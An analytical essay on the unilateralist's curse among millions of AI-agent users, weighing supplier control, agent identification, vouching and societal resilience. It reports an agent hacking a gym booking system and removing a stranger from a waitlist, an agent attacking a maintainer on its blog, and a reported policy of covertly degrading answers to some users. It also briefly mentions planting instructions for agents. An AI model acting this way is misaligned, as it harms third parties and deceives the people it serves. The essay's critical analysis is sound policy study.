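Critics of this approach object to giving a few companies and officials so much power, however well they use it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". His example is an Anthropic policy under which Fable 5 could give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model, without telling them. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects mainly that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

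The government's power attracts similar criticism. An executive order earlier in June had ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the Fable order the kind of compulsory approval that the president had disclaimed. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) notes that the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and warns that officials can use safety measures to discipline a company they dislike. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a measure is meant for safety or for discipline. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the administration still hadn't published its framework for reviewing models by mid-October. Anthropic thinks that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

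The arithmetic of the curse partly supports this objection. A single decider makes fewer harmful mistakes than a million naive ones, but each mistake applies to everyone. Giving more people the power to refuse also creates the spoiling version of the curse. If a company alone decides on an initiative worth +1, the initiative goes ahead 84% of the time. If a government must also approve, and judges independently, the figure falls to 71%.

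The Stimson Center would rather spend money and attention on repairing software and protecting infrastructure, because open-weight models will catch up anyway. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. The measured gap similarly implies that limits on closed models can give people time, and that the value of those limits depends on how people use it.

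In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) worry more about platforms controlling people's everyday activities than about catastrophe. An agent that shops, reads and writes for someone learns a great deal about that person, and a platform company could use this knowledge to steer purchases or to stop users from doing things it disapproves of. Kapoor and colleagues want agents that answer only to their users and run on the users' own hardware or in a private cloud. They also want the public to have access to models that platforms don't own.

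Their proposal for agents that no company can steer conflicts directly with supplier control as a remedy for the curse, because no company could restrain those agents either. Millions of separate people would again decide how much autonomy the agents have. Kapoor and colleagues observe that built-in limits constrain most ordinary users, although determined people can get around them. Supplier control therefore places the greatest burden on the people least likely to be dangerous, and the argument for it is strongest where ordinary carelessness does serious harm.

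### A licence plate for an agent

Users could keep the decision and answer for it instead. Cars offer a model: drivers choose where to go, but a number plate connects each car to somebody in a register. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe the parts of a comparable system for agents, which could work like this:

1. A company or public body confirms who the user is, as a bank does when someone opens an account.
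2. It links this identity to the particular agent that the user runs, as distinct from other people's copies of the same software. The user's name can stay private. A trusted intermediary might hold it, so that websites learn only that a real person is responsible.
3. An auditor or supplier certifies facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy its user has granted.
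4. The agent receives an ID, a unique identifier that leads to its certificates and to the linked identity. Cryptography makes the ID hard to forge.
5. Websites and other agents check the ID before they deal with the agent, and can turn away agents that have none.
6. If the agent does harm, the victim reports the ID, and the intermediary reveals the user's identity to whoever is entitled to know it. Internet providers already do something similar in criminal investigations.

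Existing tools identify agents only partially and unreliably. A login identifies an agent on one service but doesn't link it to its activity elsewhere. Internet addresses change, and several people may share one. An agent can also split a harmful task among other agents that it starts, but a shared ID would link them all to the same user.

Certificates are the weakest part of the scheme. A project might want to admit only agents whose owners read everything before it goes out, but an auditor can't easily check what an owner reads. Chan and colleagues cite as a warning TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies in the early days of the web, often without checking them. One researcher found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the others, perhaps because the sites with the most to hide had the strongest reason to buy a certificate.

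The system also depends on widespread adoption. A website that requires IDs loses most of its visitors if few agents have them, and users have no reason to get an ID if few websites require one.

### What companies and standards bodies have adopted

Several companies have adopted parts of this scheme, mainly the parts that identify the supplier. Cloudflare, for example, has a "Verified" status for bots. Since 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has attached a cryptographic signature to its web requests, which lets a website confirm that they come from OpenAI's software but doesn't reveal which user the agent is acting for. In October 2025 the payment company Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, under which an approved shopping agent can also pass on information that helps a shop recognise the customer.

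The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in 2025 on how bots can sign their requests. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how organisations should identify their AI agents and control what each one may do.

A supplier's signature is enough for some purposes. A website can block all of that supplier's agents or complain to the company, which can look up the customer. But people who run their own agents can omit the signature, and an agent that works through an ordinary browser can pass for a human visitor. The website must then either admit unidentified visitors or demand identification from everyone, including people who have no agent.

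### Vouching for strangers

Maintainers of free software have tried a method that doesn't require legal names. Changing an unfamiliar program used to take enough work to deter most people who didn't understand it. AI tools removed that obstacle, and maintainers began receiving a great many contributions that looked plausible but took a long time to check.

In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the program Ghostty, released Vouch, a tool that lets a project accept contributions only from people a trusted member has vouched for. The project keeps the approved usernames in a text file, where it can also list people it has denounced. It can also rely on other projects' lists, so a contributor trusted by one project doesn't have to start again in the next.

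Vouching restores a small, known group around each project, although its members may otherwise be strangers. A username is enough to identify someone, because the group relies on that person's record and on whether somebody else will vouch for it. A member who vouches for a careless newcomer risks some of their own reputation.

But admission can also suffer from the curse. Suppose that any of 20 members can let a newcomer in, and that each has a 1% chance of wrongly vouching for a particular careless newcomer. There is then an 18% chance that at least one member does, and the most trusting member decides for the whole project. Requiring two members to vouch lowers the chance to less than 2%, if they judge independently. Projects that rely on each other's lists have the same problem on a larger scale, because the most lenient project can admit people to all the others.

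A stricter rule also keeps out more good contributors, especially beginners who know nobody. And it can only block actions that need approval. Shambaugh had already rejected a contribution from the agent MJ Rathbun when it attacked him on its own blog, where it could post freely.

### What a name changes

Identifying users makes it possible to blame and exclude them, which can deter selfish users. A smaller fine is also enough to deter them when they are more likely to get caught. An ID could make getting caught much more likely when the harm has an obvious victim who can report it. It would help less when nobody notices the harm or knows that an AI agent caused it.

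The fear of blame can also make well-meaning optimists more careful. Suppose it leads each of a million users to act only if they estimate an initiative's value at +2 or more. The chance that somebody carries out an initiative worth −3 then falls from near-certainty to 25%. This works like shading, except that users don't have to understand the curse or know how many others there are.

Knowing users' names would make several other remedies easier. An organiser could give each person one vote, since one user could no longer pose as thousands. Suppliers could count people more accurately, and the proposer of a moratorium would know whom to notify. Voting and counting don't require names, though, only proof that each participant is a different real person.

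Identifying ten million people doesn't reduce their number or make them agree. Thomas Austin brought his rabbits to Australia under his own name, and the staff of *The Progressive* put their names to an article about the hydrogen bomb. They expected to do good, so they had no reason to hide. Fear of blame might have deterred them, but it could not have corrected their estimates of how much good they would do. People who want to cause harm can avoid an identification system with a stolen ID or an AI agent that has no ID, and some of them won't care whether they are identified.

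### The cost to privacy

Collecting identities creates a new danger even if nobody publishes them. Chan and colleagues warn that a leak could expose people to harassment. They also warn that an attacker who knows which agent belongs to a wealthy person, and which services it uses, can plant instructions where the agent will read them. The intermediary holding the names would also have a great deal of power, and somebody has to decide who may ask for them and on what grounds.

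Losing anonymity could silence people who have done nothing wrong. An employee might use an agent to publish evidence of a company's misconduct, or a citizen might use one to criticise a government. If every agent can be traced to its owner, these people must trust the intermediary to refuse improper requests for their identity. Chan and colleagues conclude that identification may not be appropriate for every use of an agent. It seems better to require it for payments or changes to widely used software than for blog posts, though agents could then still publish posts without identification, as MJ Rathbun did.

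Identification also makes it easier to exclude people for reasons unrelated to their conduct. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to determine their users' nationality. If Anthropic had had such controls, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans while cutting off everyone else. A government that can shut out foreigners without inconveniencing its voters has less reason to hesitate.

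## Does the curse have to be lifted at all?

Most of the remedies prevent some good initiatives, reduce users' privacy, or give a few companies more power. These drawbacks are justified only if the extra initiatives that the curse produces do serious harm, and many bad ideas come to nothing even after somebody starts them. If other people usually catch the mistakes in time, it matters much less that millions of strangers can't coordinate.

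### Letting someone else catch the mistake

In his 2016 reply, Armstrong accepts Bostrom and colleagues' argument and asks where it matters in practice. He imagines a researcher whose software finds a promising molecule for treating malaria but also flags possible side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, even though many others are running similar searches and the curse therefore seems to be a reason to hold it back. A molecule has to get through many further stages before it becomes a drug, and many of them exist only to find side effects and dangers.

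He makes a similar point about markets. An entrepreneur whose idea most people consider worthless is probably wrong, but society benefits when such entrepreneurs try. More generally, institutions adapt to past problems, so a society can work well even if its members don't reason perfectly. Armstrong doubts that a single city would start a geoengineering project against the wishes of the rest of the world, because governments already negotiate over problems such as pollution and would share their estimates while negotiating.

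The drug example works because the researcher can't skip the trials. The researcher can propose a drug but can't put it on sale, so this isn't strictly a unilateralist situation. An AI agent with permission to publish needs nobody else's approval, so a later check has to stop the harm itself.

How well this works depends on the kind of check. Suppose an initiative has a value of −3, so that about 1,350 of a million naive actors attempt it. A filter with an independent 99% chance of stopping each attempt still lets about 14 through. But if every attempt relies on the same software flaw, and a repair has a 99% chance of closing it, the chance that any attempt succeeds is 1%, whether there are five users or a million.

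Armstrong lists tail risks, which are very unlikely but extremely harmful events, as one of three areas where people should still worry about the curse. Society prepares badly for these events because they are rare and people forget them. Data on them is also scarce, so people rely on theoretical models and disagree more. If the typical error doubles, the chance that at least one of a million naive actors launches an initiative with a value of −5 rises from 25% to near-certainty.

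The second area is activities that governments regulate poorly, such as the sale of leaded petrol in the 1920s, when no government was equipped to catch the pollution it caused. The third is new technologies, which often have no rules yet. Armstrong said that future AI falls into all three areas, but explicitly excluded the AI of 2016.

Today's personal agents are new and the law on them is unsettled, but booking a restaurant table poses little tail risk. Armstrong also argues that small companies can worry less about the curse than large ones, because governments can more easily regulate a small company's product away afterwards, whereas a harmful product that millions of people like is hard to withdraw. A single agent user is like the small company, but a permission that 10 million Muse users have come to rely on is hard to withdraw, like a large company's product.

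### When a mistake can be undone

Bostrom and colleagues also think that the curse is milder when people can undo an initiative, and we can use the yes-or-no model to calculate by how much. In the earlier example, a million users have impressions that are right 75% of the time. We count a missed good initiative as a loss of 1. A harmful launch is also a loss of 1 if the damage is permanent, but only 0.1 if repairs remove 90% of it. The table shows the average loss per initiative.

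| | Naive users | Users who shade correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent damage | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Repairs remove 90% of the damage | 0.050 | 0.044 |

When damage is permanent, shading saves 0.19 per initiative. When damage can be repaired well, shading saves only 0.006, so naive users do almost as well as perfectly rational ones. Even users who shade correctly then let 82% of harmful initiatives go ahead, because trying something and fixing it later is better than missing a good idea.

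The calculation leaves out the cost of repairs, which can be large if thousands of users make the same mistake. It also assumes somebody notices the damage. Bostrom and colleagues warn that bad consequences that aren't obvious may occur before anyone sees a problem.

### Galileo, Ellsberg and other mavericks

Even permanent initiatives may do more good than harm on the whole. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not be better off if everyone had followed the principle of conformity in the past. Much of what people now consider progress began with someone whom most contemporaries opposed. In the 2013 version of their paper, they called it "embarrassing for our argumentation" that the principle could be read to mean Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped arguing that the Earth moves around the Sun.

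The 2016 version drops Galileo but keeps a harder case, Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among the officials who could have leaked the papers, he would have concluded that he should not leak them.

A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes further. It adds examples such as Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. The post argues that many things already discourage people from acting alone: the instinct to conform, loyalty to friends, the difficulty of finding a better way to do something, and punishments ranging from a missed promotion to execution. A general principle of conformity would only add to these. Where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, it says the dangers are well known and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. It concludes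 that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to the specific harm it would do.

The history of nuclear weapons does not fit this last claim well. The staff of *The Progressive*, who revealed the workings of the hydrogen bomb, meant well. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction might produce an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. By telling his colleagues, he set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

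Schindler and Tubman are weak counterexamples for a different reason. Nazis and slaveholders were not trying to serve the common good, so their opposition was no evidence that Schindler and Tubman had misjudged it.

Ellsberg's colleagues are a less clear case, because their silence could have had several causes. A reader replying to the post pointed out that many of them were involved in what the papers revealed. They also had good reason to fear prison. Suppose 100 officials could leak a document, and each one's impression of whether leaking would do good is right 75% of the time. If all of them acted on their impressions, the silence of the other 99 would be overwhelming evidence against leaking. But if only one in 100 of those in favour would dare to leak, their silence would be only weak evidence. An official with a favourable impression could then still be about 65% confident that leaking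 would do good. Because fear would already have restrained the group, the principle of conformity would require little further restraint, although under the imagined-vote norm this official might still have to keep quiet.

### How the philosophers reply

Bostrom and colleagues give three main replies to the argument from history. The first is that people may remember successes better than failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that acting alone did more harm than good. If one initiative in ten succeeds, and a success does 100 times as much good as a failure does harm, the ten initiatives bring a net gain equal to 91 times the harm of one failure. Finding out whether acting alone did more harm than good would require adding up all the benefits and harms, and nobody has a list of the forgotten failures.

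The second reply is to count more people in the imagined vote, since outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. But he would have had to guess how people would vote on documents they had never seen, and a person who decides whose votes to count can often get the result they want.

The third reply is that the curse may have been useful because it offset other pressures. If scholars of past centuries deferred too much to authority, a tendency to act alone would have brought them closer to the right balance. Removing that tendency but not the excessive deference could then make things worse. The 2013 version compares this to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other.

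That version also suggests that humanity may have been lucky. One would normally expect luck to run out over many centuries, but the bets may all have depended on whether science and innovation do more good than harm. A long series of successes would then be closer to one win than to thousands of independent ones. If luck is the explanation, people should adopt the principle of conformity now, but if the curse was offsetting too much deference, they should first check whether that deference still exists.

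The pressure against acting alone seems weak among users of AI agents. An anonymous user has little to fear from the punishments that the forum post describes, and agents reduce the effort of trying something new. Even pressure that was right for a small group would be far too weak for millions. For example, pressure that makes everyone require an estimate of at least +1 before acting is about right for four actors. But among a million, about 23,000 would still go ahead with an initiative whose value is −1.

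In another reply to the post, a commenter grants that acting alone has mostly been good but argues that this could suddenly change, because new technologies can do global and permanent damage. Someone answers that people in every age could have said the same. Both can be right about different uses of an agent. The historical record is a fair reason to tolerate experiments with limited consequences, but it is little guide to the first technology that lets one person do irreparable harm, because the world has not yet faced one.

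### Defences that need no list of users

Society can also make itself harder to damage, whoever is using the AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments and companies will find it increasingly hard to control who has access to a given capability. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate the paper cites, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. If the number of developers keeps growing, controlling them would mean supervising ever smaller organisations and perhaps eventually individuals.

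Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend adaptation, by which they mean reducing the harm that a capability does once people have it. They distinguish three kinds of measure and illustrate them with phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to get into a company's systems:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The company might make its employees' contact details harder to find.
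- Defence stops the attempt from succeeding. The company can train its staff and install software that flags suspicious messages.
- Remedy limits the damage after a success. The company might keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't rely on what was stolen.

None of these measures requires a list of the people who might send such an email. They also don't depend on users' motives, so they work against selfish users and, up to a point, against people who want to cause harm.

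The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar strategy, which they call resilience, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that the main defences cannot be inside the model, because it often lacks the facts that determine whether a request is harmful. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or phishing, but an email filter or a web browser may still catch the fraud. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies also creates a single point of failure, since one leaked model defeats the restriction.

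Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). For many years, they write, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws far faster than an unaided person. Attackers could use these programs, but so could defenders, who had better access to their own systems, and the programs became standard tools of defence. They admit that earlier transitions were painful. In the early days of internet attacks, for example, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites.

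*AI is Not Normal Technology* allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, while denying that AI resembles earlier technologies. Its reason is that defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up.

Resilience, like Armstrong's institutions, depends on someone noticing harm and repairing it before it spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that this is easier in some fields than others. After a car crash, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, while researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Bernardi and colleagues expect AI's harms to be harder to trace than those of smoking, and society took decades to respond to smoking even after its dangers were widely understood.

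### A place on the waiting list

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an ordinary user's agent had harmed a stranger. The user, identified only as Andrew, had asked OpenClaw to book his gym classes. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up.

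Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user*, describes an agent that discovered a gym's booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested this by removing the person at the top of the list, which moved its user, Andrew, up to third. When it told Andrew what it had done, he told it to undo the change, but it couldn't put the other person back.

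The evidence has limits. The later accounts rely on ABC's report, and Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, said the newest models from leading companies would usually refuse to behave this way. But ABC published parts of the conversation between Andrew and the agent, and the government took the report seriously. The Australian Signals Directorate's advisory, ASD (2026), appeared the next day and warned that agents may take shortcuts their users did not intend.

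The incident only partly meets the condition under which restraint is unnecessary. Andrew noticed the harm and objected, but only because the agent told him about it. The person who lost the place could easily have assumed it was a computer error, and a less considerate user might have kept the place and said nothing.

The immediate repair failed because the software let anyone remove a customer but not put one back. The gym's staff could presumably have corrected the list by hand if they knew whom to restore, and losing a place on a waiting list is a small harm. The same agent behaviour in a hospital's booking system could delay someone's treatment.

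Preventing further harm went better. Andrew had his agent write to the software's provider about the flaw. If the provider fixes it, no careless or malicious user's agent can use it again. The strongest point in favour of resilience is that one repair can protect a gym's customers from millions of people whom nobody could have persuaded to be careful.

But the case also casts doubt on an argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. They expect the robot's owner to shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important, because organisations test new technology on less critical tasks first. Andrew's agent behaved much like this robot, and he kept using it, if only to report the flaw. A private person can also give an agent broad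 access on the first day, without the tests an organisation would run.

The ASD advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, to avoid giving them broad access and to approve their actions. The advice about choosing safe tasks would not have helped Andrew much, because booking a gym class is already very low-risk. The danger came from what the agent could access and how little it asked before acting.

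It is also unclear who would have to pay for the damage. TNW's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* describes "something of a legal vacuum", in which the user, OpenClaw's developers, the model's supplier and the gym might each be responsible. This is close to what Armstrong meant by an under-regulated area, where he thought people should take more care themselves.

### Harm that nobody reports

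Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that companies may not report incidents even where the law seems to require it. One of its examples is a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal, which took longer to come to light than the break-in at Hugging Face. If an incident at a government portal can take a while to become public, harm to a small business may never become public at all.

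Small organisations also have the weakest defences. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and concede that governments have done too little to protect them. Resilience needs money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a government can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) concludes from the gym case that defences must improve very fast. One of his readers describes a friend with no training in software who is building a website to rent out a holiday home. AI tools make such projects easier, so there may soon be many more sites that nobody knows how to repair.

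One advantage of having many users is that flaws are reported sooner. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody reports a flaw each time an agent exploits it. On average, the first report comes after 100 incidents. If a thousand agents exploit the flaw each week, that takes less than a day, and a prompt repair can prevent most of the harm. But if someone publishes instructions for making a dangerous virus, the first incident may do all the damage.
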